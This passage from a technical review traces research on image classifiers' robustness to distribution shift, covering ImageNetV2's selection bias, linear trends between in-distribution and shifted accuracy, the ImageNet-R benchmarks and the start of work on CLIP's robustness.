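Average robustness over many corruptions thus predicted robustness poorly on the two sets of photographs and moderately well on video frames. Single corruptions were sometimes better predictors. For example, robustness to brightness changes, measured on the published ImageNet-C files, had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes scored 0.28 points below the line on ImageNetV2, so the correlation doesn't mean that training on the corruption helps.

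Training on some corruptions did help on video. On the main frames of YTBB-Robust, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression gave an effective robustness of +5.4 points and a relative robustness of +6.3. Training on Gaussian noise gave +3.6 and +4.0. Neither method had a comparable effect on ImageNetV2, and Taori and colleagues could not explain the difference.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust count a network as wrong if it misclassifies any of the similar frames around the main one. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly, had mixed results on these tests. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. They lost less accuracy between the main frame and the worst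 one, but started so much lower that an ordinary ResNet-50 still got more of the worst frames right.

All seven natural shifts in the main study consist of photographs or video frames, so the results might not apply to renditions, which the ImageNet-R team tested in its reply.

### ImageNetV2 and its selection bias

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNetV2, which has the closest fit and is the only one of the seven to cover all 1,000 classes. When Recht and colleagues built it, at least ten online workers judged whether each candidate photograph showed the intended class. The share who said it did is the photograph's selection frequency. A low value usually means the object is hard to identify or the label is wrong.

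Recht and colleagues made three versions of the test from the same pool of candidates:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's own frequencies, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks after AlexNet. The first version became the standard ImageNetV2 because it seemed closest to the original, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements. Its photographs were puzzling because they were much harder to classify despite having a slightly higher selection frequency.

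In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to measurement noise. They compared the procedure to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you toss every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads each time, their records match those of the rigged coins, but they still have only a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. ImageNet's images had already passed one selection, while the new candidates came almost straight from Flickr. A Flickr photograph that eight of ten workers marked was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a mediocre one that had scored well by chance.

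In their simplest mathematical model, the true selection frequencies of Flickr photographs follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and ImageNet's follow one shifted slightly towards higher values. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, the matched test set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}.$$

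With 10 workers and both parameters equal to 2, about 29% of the new test set is effectively unfiltered Flickr images. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new photographs were harder after all. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they screened their workers. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new measurements cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and statistically modeling the remaining noise cut it to 3.6 (±1.5). They also found the bias in the original data, where repeating the matching with five workers per photograph instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

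Accuracy on the corrected ImageNetV2 still follows a straight line, so comparing networks with a baseline still makes sense. But the slope of that line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. Recht and colleagues had taken a slope above 1 as a sign that newer networks lose less accuracy, and the corrected data no longer support this.

The bias also affects how to interpret the distance between the line and equal accuracy. Taori and colleagues treat equal accuracy on both tests as the ideal and describe the best networks as far from it, but most of the gap on ImageNetV2 comes from a difference in selection frequency. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) supports that ideal, because the five trained people it tested were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every network lost accuracy. Both findings can be true if the new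 photographs are harder in ways that trained people can handle and networks can't.

### Where the line holds

Miller and colleagues, including Taori, Shankar and Schmidt, asked whether such lines appear beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data. They rescaled the accuracies with the probit transform, which is similar to the logit. It replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area under the curve to its left.

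| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with brightness changes | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
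| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line. Taori and colleagues found the same when they removed training images.

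The effect of pretraining depended on the dataset. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate on both tests but stayed on the line. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line from the others. Miller and colleagues suggested that ImageNet's varied viewpoints might help with cameras in new positions, while satellite images are all taken from above.

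### Why there might be a line

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple explanation. Suppose that every image has a difficulty $t$, every network $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-t)$. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the network's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

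On any test of this kind, the probit of a network's accuracy is then a linear function of its skill. Plotting the probit accuracies on two such tests against each other therefore gives a straight line, even if the tests differ in difficulty. This explanation assumes that a single number, skill, is enough to describe a network. Effective robustness measures how far a network departs from the line when that assumption fails.

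Miller and colleagues derived a line from the data instead. In their model there are two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and each example is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu y$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ takes the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_1=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

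The shift multiplies the spread by $\gamma$ and moves the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. Putting the new values into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, any classifier with 90% accuracy will score about 81.5% under the shift, however it was trained.

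Under this model, a line should also fail in three cases. First, an attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to align with it, which is why adversarial examples do not follow the trend. Second, pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$, which could lift a network above the line. Third, a shift may change the shape of the cloud, not only its size and position.

Miller and colleagues found an example of the third case in CIFAR-10-C. Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. With this noise on CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs. The theoretical model is much simpler than real images, but it correctly predicted which of these two similar corruptions would give a linear trend. The linear fit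 was also closer on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, which Miller and colleagues left unexplained.

### Where the line fails

The clearest natural exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which a model must detect breast cancer. The shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably, and pretraining on ImageNet did not restore a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one.

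A line can also slope downward, if relying on the background raises a network's accuracy on one dataset and lowers it on the other. Wenzel and colleagues looked for such trade-offs in a large study and found none. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues argued that this study had compared too narrow a range of models.

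Teney and colleagues took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using different random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on hospitals in the training data had lower accuracy on the new hospital. This trade-off was not visible when they plotted all ten networks together and included only the versions retrained for ten passes.

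These versions differed very little in ordinary accuracy. The trade-off became obvious only when Teney and colleagues used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Even then, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with ordinary accuracy and fell only near the top. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They rightly point out that a researcher who always keeps the version with the highest ordinary accuracy will miss any version with lower ordinary accuracy that does better on new data.

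In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced inverse lines. In one experiment, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Networks that memorised all the wrong labels showed an inverse line. The line sloped upwards when the labels were clean and, less clearly, when networks stopped short of memorising the wrong labels. The line also reversed for handwritten digits with misleading colours once enough labels were wrong.

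Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using features unrelated to the task. Relying on those features does little harm on familiar data, but a shift that changes them can change the network's answers. In a simulation with a linear classifier, adding more mislabelled data raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy under the shift. The experiments show that accuracy under a shift does not always rise with ordinary accuracy. But few ImageNet labels are wrong, so experiments with this much label noise give little reason to doubt the rising trend on ImageNetV2.

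### Progress along the line

A network can be more accurate than another under a shift and still have an effective robustness of zero. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose from 44.0% for AlexNet to 72.2% for the best networks that Recht and colleagues tested. Nearly all of this 28-point gain was along the line, so it doesn't count as effective robustness. The largest gain above the line in the table of data-rich networks was 2.1 points.

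Someone choosing a classifier for shifted pictures should therefore look at accuracy under the shift. Of the two hypothetical networks, the better choice is the one that scores 76%, even though it lost more accuracy. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that where the line holds, the network with the highest ordinary accuracy is also the best choice under the shift. A larger network whose accuracy under the shift rises only as much as the line predicts is still a real improvement for its users, even if researchers don't call it more robust.

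Effective robustness is more useful for testing whether a method adds robustness beyond what better general accuracy would bring. The result still depends on which networks define the baseline and which test measures ordinary accuracy, so researchers who later studied web-trained models used several reference tests.

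## 2020–2021: ImageNet-R and the test of four explanations

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of Taori and colleagues' study with four new test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains renditions. They used the sets to compare four explanations of what makes a classifier robust, and concluded that data augmentation can help with natural shifts after all.

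### Renditions of 200 objects

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 pictures from 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to collect exactly the kinds of picture that ImageNet's makers had excluded. (The exclusion was not watertight. A handful of ImageNet classes, such as triceratops, contain many renditions.)

The ImageNet-R team searched mainly on Flickr, combining the name of an object with a word such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" or "video game". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students then removed any with a wrong label or more than one label. The team also added line drawings from an earlier collection, ImageNet-Sketch, after deleting mirrored copies, black images and a faulty "pirate ship" class. They chose classes partly by how many renditions were available, since people draw some objects, such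 as strawberries, far more often than others, such as radiators.

People are good at recognising objects in such pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Biederman and Ju in which people recognised line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs. A network that relies on texture should do worse, because a plush or origami dog lacks the texture of real fur.

For comparison, the team used the ordinary ImageNet validation pictures of the same 200 classes, which they called ImageNet-200. ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of these wrong, compared with 23.9% across all 1,000 classes, because it has fewer and more distinct classes to choose from. On the renditions it gets 63.9% wrong. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still measures the drop this way but notes that the renditions have no direct photographic counterparts. The 56-point gap is therefore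 between two different collections of pictures, whereas in ImageNet-C each damaged picture has a clean original.

### Storefronts, clothing and real blur

A painting differs from a photograph in many ways at once, whereas two of the companion datasets change one factor at a time and don't alter texture.

StreetView StoreFronts consists of pictures of shop fronts that an object detector cropped from Google Street View. The classifier must name the type of business, such as bakery, bank or car wash, from a list of 20. The 200,000 training pictures were all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of the four test sets has roughly 10,000 pictures and changes one of these conditions. Two use pictures from earlier years (2017 and 2018), one uses pictures from an older camera, and one uses pictures from France.

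DeepFashion Remixed rearranges the clothing photographs of the DeepFashion2 dataset. Its 48,000 training pictures show clothes at medium size, partly hidden and without zoom. Eight test sets change the size, the amount hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. Because a picture can show several garments, the score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network ranks the garments that are present above those that are not.

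Real Blurry Images is much smaller, with 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found them by searching Flickr for the class name and the word "blurry". They wanted to know whether the simulated blurs in ImageNet-C predict how networks handle blur from real cameras.

### The four explanations

The four explanations attribute robustness to larger models, self-attention, diverse data augmentation and pretraining. Self-attention here means SE and CBAM, small modules added to a convolutional network to help it relate distant parts of a picture. CBAM had already raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 6.9%, which was some evidence that such modules improve robustness.

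The case for pretraining rested on two papers from 2019. Kaiming He and colleagues had recently questioned whether pretraining was worthwhile, because networks trained from scratch caught up on standard tasks with enough training. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted this for ordinary accuracy but argued that pretraining had other benefits. They pretrained networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then trained them briefly on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

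Pretraining helped most clearly against adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained from scratch had 87.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 45.8% under attack. With pretraining, accuracy under attack rose to 57.4%, while clean accuracy was almost the same (87.1%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 24.3% to 33.5%. The pretraining had to include adversarial examples too, since ordinary pretraining gave no substantial protection.

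Pretraining also helped networks learn from wrongly labelled data. Averaged over mislabelling rates from zero to 100%, it cut the CIFAR-10 error from 28.7% to 15.9%. It also more than halved the mismatch between a CIFAR-10 network's confidence and its accuracy. To check whether the networks were merely reusing what they knew about similar objects, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data. Accuracy under attack fell by only about one percentage point. These results made pretraining a plausible remedy for distribution shift, but none of the experiments tested it on blurred pictures or renditions.

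In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A to test networks pretrained on the hashtags of nearly a billion Instagram pictures. The networks came from *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* by Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), who got their best ImageNet results with 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's classes. Orhan compared two ResNeXt-101 networks of the same design, one of them pretrained in this way. Pretraining raised ordinary accuracy by only 2.9 points, from 79.3% to 82.2%, but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 10.2% to 45.4%. The largest Instagram network reached 61.0% on ImageNet-A. Pretraining also reduced the accuracy lost to corruption, lowering the relative mCE on ImageNet-C from 91.1 to 65.6.

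Orhan also found limits to the benefits of pretraining. The pretrained network classified 34.4% of images correctly under a ten-step adversarial attack, where the ordinary network got none right, but a 50-step attack reduced this to 0.1%. Pretraining on a billion images weakened the bias towards texture but left most of it in place. When shape and texture conflicted, the pretrained network classified images by shape 39.1% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary network and 95.9% for people.

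### Results on renditions

| Network and training | ImageNet-200 error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| with pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| with self-attention (CBAM) | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| with stylised images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
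| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 |

Data augmentation and larger models both reduced error on renditions. Together, DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through damaged image-to-image networks, and AugMix, which blends edited copies of an image, cut ResNet-50's error by 10.7 points. ResNet-152, with more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, had an error 5.2 points lower. The gap between error on renditions and error on photographs can shrink even when a model gets worse on both. Adversarial training narrowed the gap more than any other method in the table because it tripled the error on photographs, and it also raised the error on renditions.

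Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the error by only 1.1 points. Self-attention did no better. Adding SE modules to ResNet-152 slightly lowered its error on photographs but raised its error on renditions from 58.7% to 60.0%.

Of DeepAugment's two source networks, EDSR, which sharpens pictures, had produced the more useful distortions on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-R, the compression network CAE did better, with an error of 58.5% against 60.3% for EDSR. A variant called Noise2Net passes pictures through small, untrained networks with random weights. Its error was 57.6%, about the same as DeepAugment's, and using all three sources together lowered the error to 56.0%. The benefit evidently does not depend on what an image-to-image network has learned.

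Hendrycks and colleagues tested larger networks on ImageNet-C than earlier experiments had. In a separate set of training runs, mCE fell from 80.6 for ResNet-50 to 74.0 for ResNet-152 and 68.5 for a 500-layer ResNet. More depth was still helping at 500 layers, but increasing depth tenfold lowered mCE by 12 points, while DeepAugment with AugMix had lowered it by 23 without adding a layer.

### Where nothing helped

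On the storefront images, a change of year or camera hardly affected the error, but a change of country roughly doubled it, whichever augmentation the network had trained with.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error under familiar conditions (%) | Error in France (%) | Range of errors with the old camera or an earlier year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 26.6 | 55.4 | 26.5 to 28.0 |
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 56.7 | 27.7 to 28.6 |
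| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 57.4 | 29.2 to 29.5 |
| Stylised images | 29.9 | 59.3 | 30.2 to 31.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 59.1 | 30.2 to 31.3 |

French shops have different architecture and signs, and distorting the colours and edges of an American pharmacy does not make it look like a French one. DeepAugment, the best single method on renditions, made the results slightly worse. The team tested only augmentation here because they could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, so the experiment does not show whether model size or pretraining would have helped. Basart reports that the team was unable to release the pictures, so other researchers could not easily test this themselves.

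The team tried all four remedies on clothing images, and none closed the gap between familiar and shifted conditions. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under familiar conditions and averaged 55.1 on the eight shifted sets, a loss of 22.5 points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the best scores, 80.8 and 58.3, but the same loss. Every other method lost between 22.1 and 23.4 points. This looks much like the linear relationship between familiar and shifted scores that Miller and colleagues later found on many other datasets.

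Pretraining helped far more than average when nobody was wearing the clothes, raising the score from 50.5 to 63.0, about four times its gain under familiar conditions. Small and heavily hidden garments remained the hardest, with scores of about 40. Random Erasure, an augmentation that deletes rectangles from training pictures to imitate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Training on stylised images raised it to 43.2, even though stylising does not hide any part of the picture.

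Hendrycks and colleagues summarised their findings in a table they called "highly simplified". A plus marks evidence that the method helps, and a minus marks no evidence or evidence against it.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
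| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

No row has a plus in every column. Basart concluded that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model governs how it responds to every shift, so a single benchmark cannot measure robustness. The clothing and storefront results are good evidence for this. The individual signs are less certain, because pretraining's minus on ImageNet-R depends on excluding the Instagram network.

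### The reply to Taori and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the claim that progress on synthetic shifts does not carry over to natural ones. They noted that augmentation had clearly helped on renditions, and that every method that lowered the error on ImageNet-C's synthetic blurs also lowered it on real blurry photographs. The two blur tests ranked the networks in nearly the same order.

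| Network and training | Error on ImageNet-C's four blurs (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| with self-attention (CBAM) | 62 | 56.5 |
| with stylised images | 61 | 56.7 |
| with pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
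| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

The gains on simulated blur carried over to real blur, but they were smaller. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by seven on real blur. AugMix alone was well ahead of ResNet-152 on simulated blur but level with it on real blur. This is consistent with Mintun and colleagues' argument that part of augmentation's benefit on ImageNet-C comes from resembling its corruptions. The real-blur test has only 1,000 photographs, so chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two, and the order of the middle rows means little.

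Taori and colleagues' objection to raw scores also applies to renditions. ResNet-152, AugMix and training on stylised images all gave errors between 58% and 59% on ImageNet-R, but their errors on photographs were 6.8%, 7.1% and 8.9% respectively. They therefore differ in effective robustness, the accuracy on renditions beyond what accuracy on photographs predicts.

The following estimate is this report's own calculation and comes from neither paper. It draws a line through the two plain networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, after a logit transform of their accuracies. ResNet-50's accuracies of 92.1% and 36.1% have logits of 2.456 and −0.571, and ResNet-152's accuracies of 93.2% and 41.3% have logits of 2.618 and −0.352. The line through these points is

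$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{R})=1.356\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{200})-3.902,$$

where $\text{acc}_{200}$ is the accuracy on ImageNet-200 and $\text{acc}_{R}$ the accuracy on ImageNet-R.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-200 accuracy (%) | Predicted ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | Actual (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 93.0 | 40.3 | 37.2 | −3.1 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 39.8 | 41.1 | +1.3 |
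| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 37.9 | 42.2 | +4.3 |
| Stylised images | 91.1 | 32.1 | 41.5 | +9.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 35.7 | 46.8 | +11.1 |

By this estimate, higher accuracy alone would explain most of AugMix's five-point gain on renditions, but almost none of the gain from DeepAugment with AugMix. Training on stylised images also helps much more than its raw score suggests. One possible reason is that the method repaints photographs in the style of artworks, and ImageNet-R contains artworks.

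A line drawn through two points is only illustrative. It cannot show how far ordinary networks scatter around it, and it cannot test the effect of size, because the calculation assumes that the larger network has no effective robustness. The slope also depends on a difference of 1.1 points in ordinary error. If ResNet-152 had misclassified 7.0% of the photographs instead of 6.8%, AugMix's advantage would shrink to 0.4 points. Faulty labels alone may explain differences that small. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, far more than the organisers' own check had found, though the share may be lower among the 200 easily distinguished classes. The result for DeepAugment with AugMix is more reliable, because that network's accuracy on photographs is almost the same as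 ResNet-50's, so the slope hardly affects the result.

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to the final version of their study and fitted a line to their full set of standard networks. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ResNet-50, close to the two-point estimate, and 11.2 on ResNeXt-101, where the two-point line gives about 7. They called this substantial. Augmentation can therefore help with natural shifts, which is consistent with their statement that there is "often little to no transfer", since they had written "often" and not "always". Basart summarized their position as the claim that ordinary accuracy entirely determines robustness to natural shifts, which is stronger than anything in their final paper.

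The narrower claim still holds. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and augmentation also made no difference on the French storefronts, another natural shift. The correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all the networks with a robustness method or extra data, but 0.76 among networks with a robustness method other than adversarial training. ImageNet-C is therefore a fair guide to how augmentation methods will compare with each other on renditions, but a poor guide to how augmentation will compare with other approaches, such as pretraining.

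Adversarial training complicates both accounts. The version that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse than ordinary training on renditions. Taori and colleagues tested another version, which also removes noise from a network's internal features. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and improved accuracy on that benchmark by 5.7 points. They could not explain why resistance to tiny pixel changes should help a network recognise drawings.

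Hendrycks and colleagues took the results on renditions as support for the texture bias account, since methods that distort texture helped. They did not measure how much each network relied on shape, so the support is indirect. Orhan's measurements fit the account less well, because the Instagram network still relied mostly on texture yet did far better on renditions than any network Hendrycks's team had trained with distorted textures.

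### The Instagram network

Instagram pretraining cut ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, while DeepAugment with AugMix cut it only to 47.9%. The claim in the paper's abstract that augmentation outperformed a model pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data holds on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R, where the pretrained network's error was almost 24 points lower.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that this was robustness. People post many pictures of drawings, toys and tattoos on Instagram. ImageNet's makers had filtered such pictures out of their dataset, but nobody had filtered them out of the Instagram data. If the network had already trained on renditions of the same objects, ImageNet-R was not a distribution shift for it. The team could not check this without access to the training pictures. They gave more weight to the ImageNet-21K results, which came from a more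 controlled comparison, and concluded that pretraining hardly helps with renditions.

The doubt is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong. ImageNet-21K has about a hundredth as many pictures as the Instagram collection, so its failure to help does not show whether a very large collection without renditions would. Renditions also can't easily explain Orhan's results, in which Instagram pretraining more than quadrupled accuracy on ImageNet-A, which consists of ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues' results were equally uneven. Several Instagram networks, and one trained on 300 million pictures from Google's JFT collection, were far above the line on ImageNet-R, by up to 29.1 points. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on 100 million Flickr pictures were near the line or below it, so quantity alone was not enough. Taori and colleagues asked the Instagram researchers how many renditions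 their collection contained, but had no figure when they published.

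## 2021–2023: CLIP and the search for the source of its robustness

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web instead of ImageNet's labels. It recognised renditions and naturally adversarial photographs far better than ImageNet-trained networks with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set. Researchers then tried to find out which part of its training made it more robust, and later whether they had measured its robustness fairly.

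### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million pictures with their captions. Its announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as choosing which of 32,768 randomly sampled captions came with a given picture.

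For a batch of $B$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. It is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of numbers, divided by a constant that the model learns. Training minimises the contrastive loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when each picture is most similar to its own caption, and the second is small when each caption is most similar to its own picture. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 5 with its own caption and 3 and 1 with two others. The first fraction is then $148.4/(148.4+20.1+2.7)=0.87$, and the penalty is 0.14. If all three similarities were equal, the penalty would be 1.10.

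To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and CLIP returns the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled training pictures for the task. Using several phrasings of each caption and averaging the results improves accuracy.

### Results on seven natural shifts

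OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and the two sets of video frames. The best version, a large vision transformer, has the same accuracy on ImageNet as a ResNet-101, so the two are easy to compare.

| Test | ResNet-101, accuracy (%) | Zero-shot CLIP, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
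| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

On average across all seven shifts, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted data. No earlier method had produced large gains in effective robustness on so many natural shifts.

The comparison with ResNet-101 overstates CLIP's advantage on some benchmarks. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the closely related ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on it. An Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 had already reached 75.8% on ImageNet-R, and the largest Instagram-pretrained network had reached 61.0% on ImageNet-A. CLIP beat these results by about 13 and 16 points, respectively.

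Some of the gain also came because CLIP can classify images using any class names. The YouTube frames include the class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so researchers testing an ImageNet network counted its predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, they could use "person" directly. Replacing ImageNet's class names with each dataset's own raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on the YouTube frames, 8.3 on the other video set and 2.3 on ObjectNet.

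### Separating the possible causes

CLIP's architecture was unlikely to be the source of its robustness, because OpenAI's ResNet and transformer versions were similarly robust. CLIP also differed from ordinary ImageNet networks in five other ways: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the use of captions, the contrastive loss, and the use of written class names at test time. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the effect of each.

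They ruled out the number of pictures as the source of the robustness without a new experiment, citing the earlier finding that training on a random part of ImageNet lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. That finding is weak evidence about CLIP's training set, which is 300 times the size of ImageNet. Public reproductions of CLIP provide better evidence. Those trained on 15 million pictures or fewer follow the same line as OpenAI's models, though at lower accuracy (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Quality Not Quantity*).

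To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both a caption and a class label. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and an old release of the full collection listed their web addresses. The researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.28 million training pictures, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the class name for 94% of these pictures.

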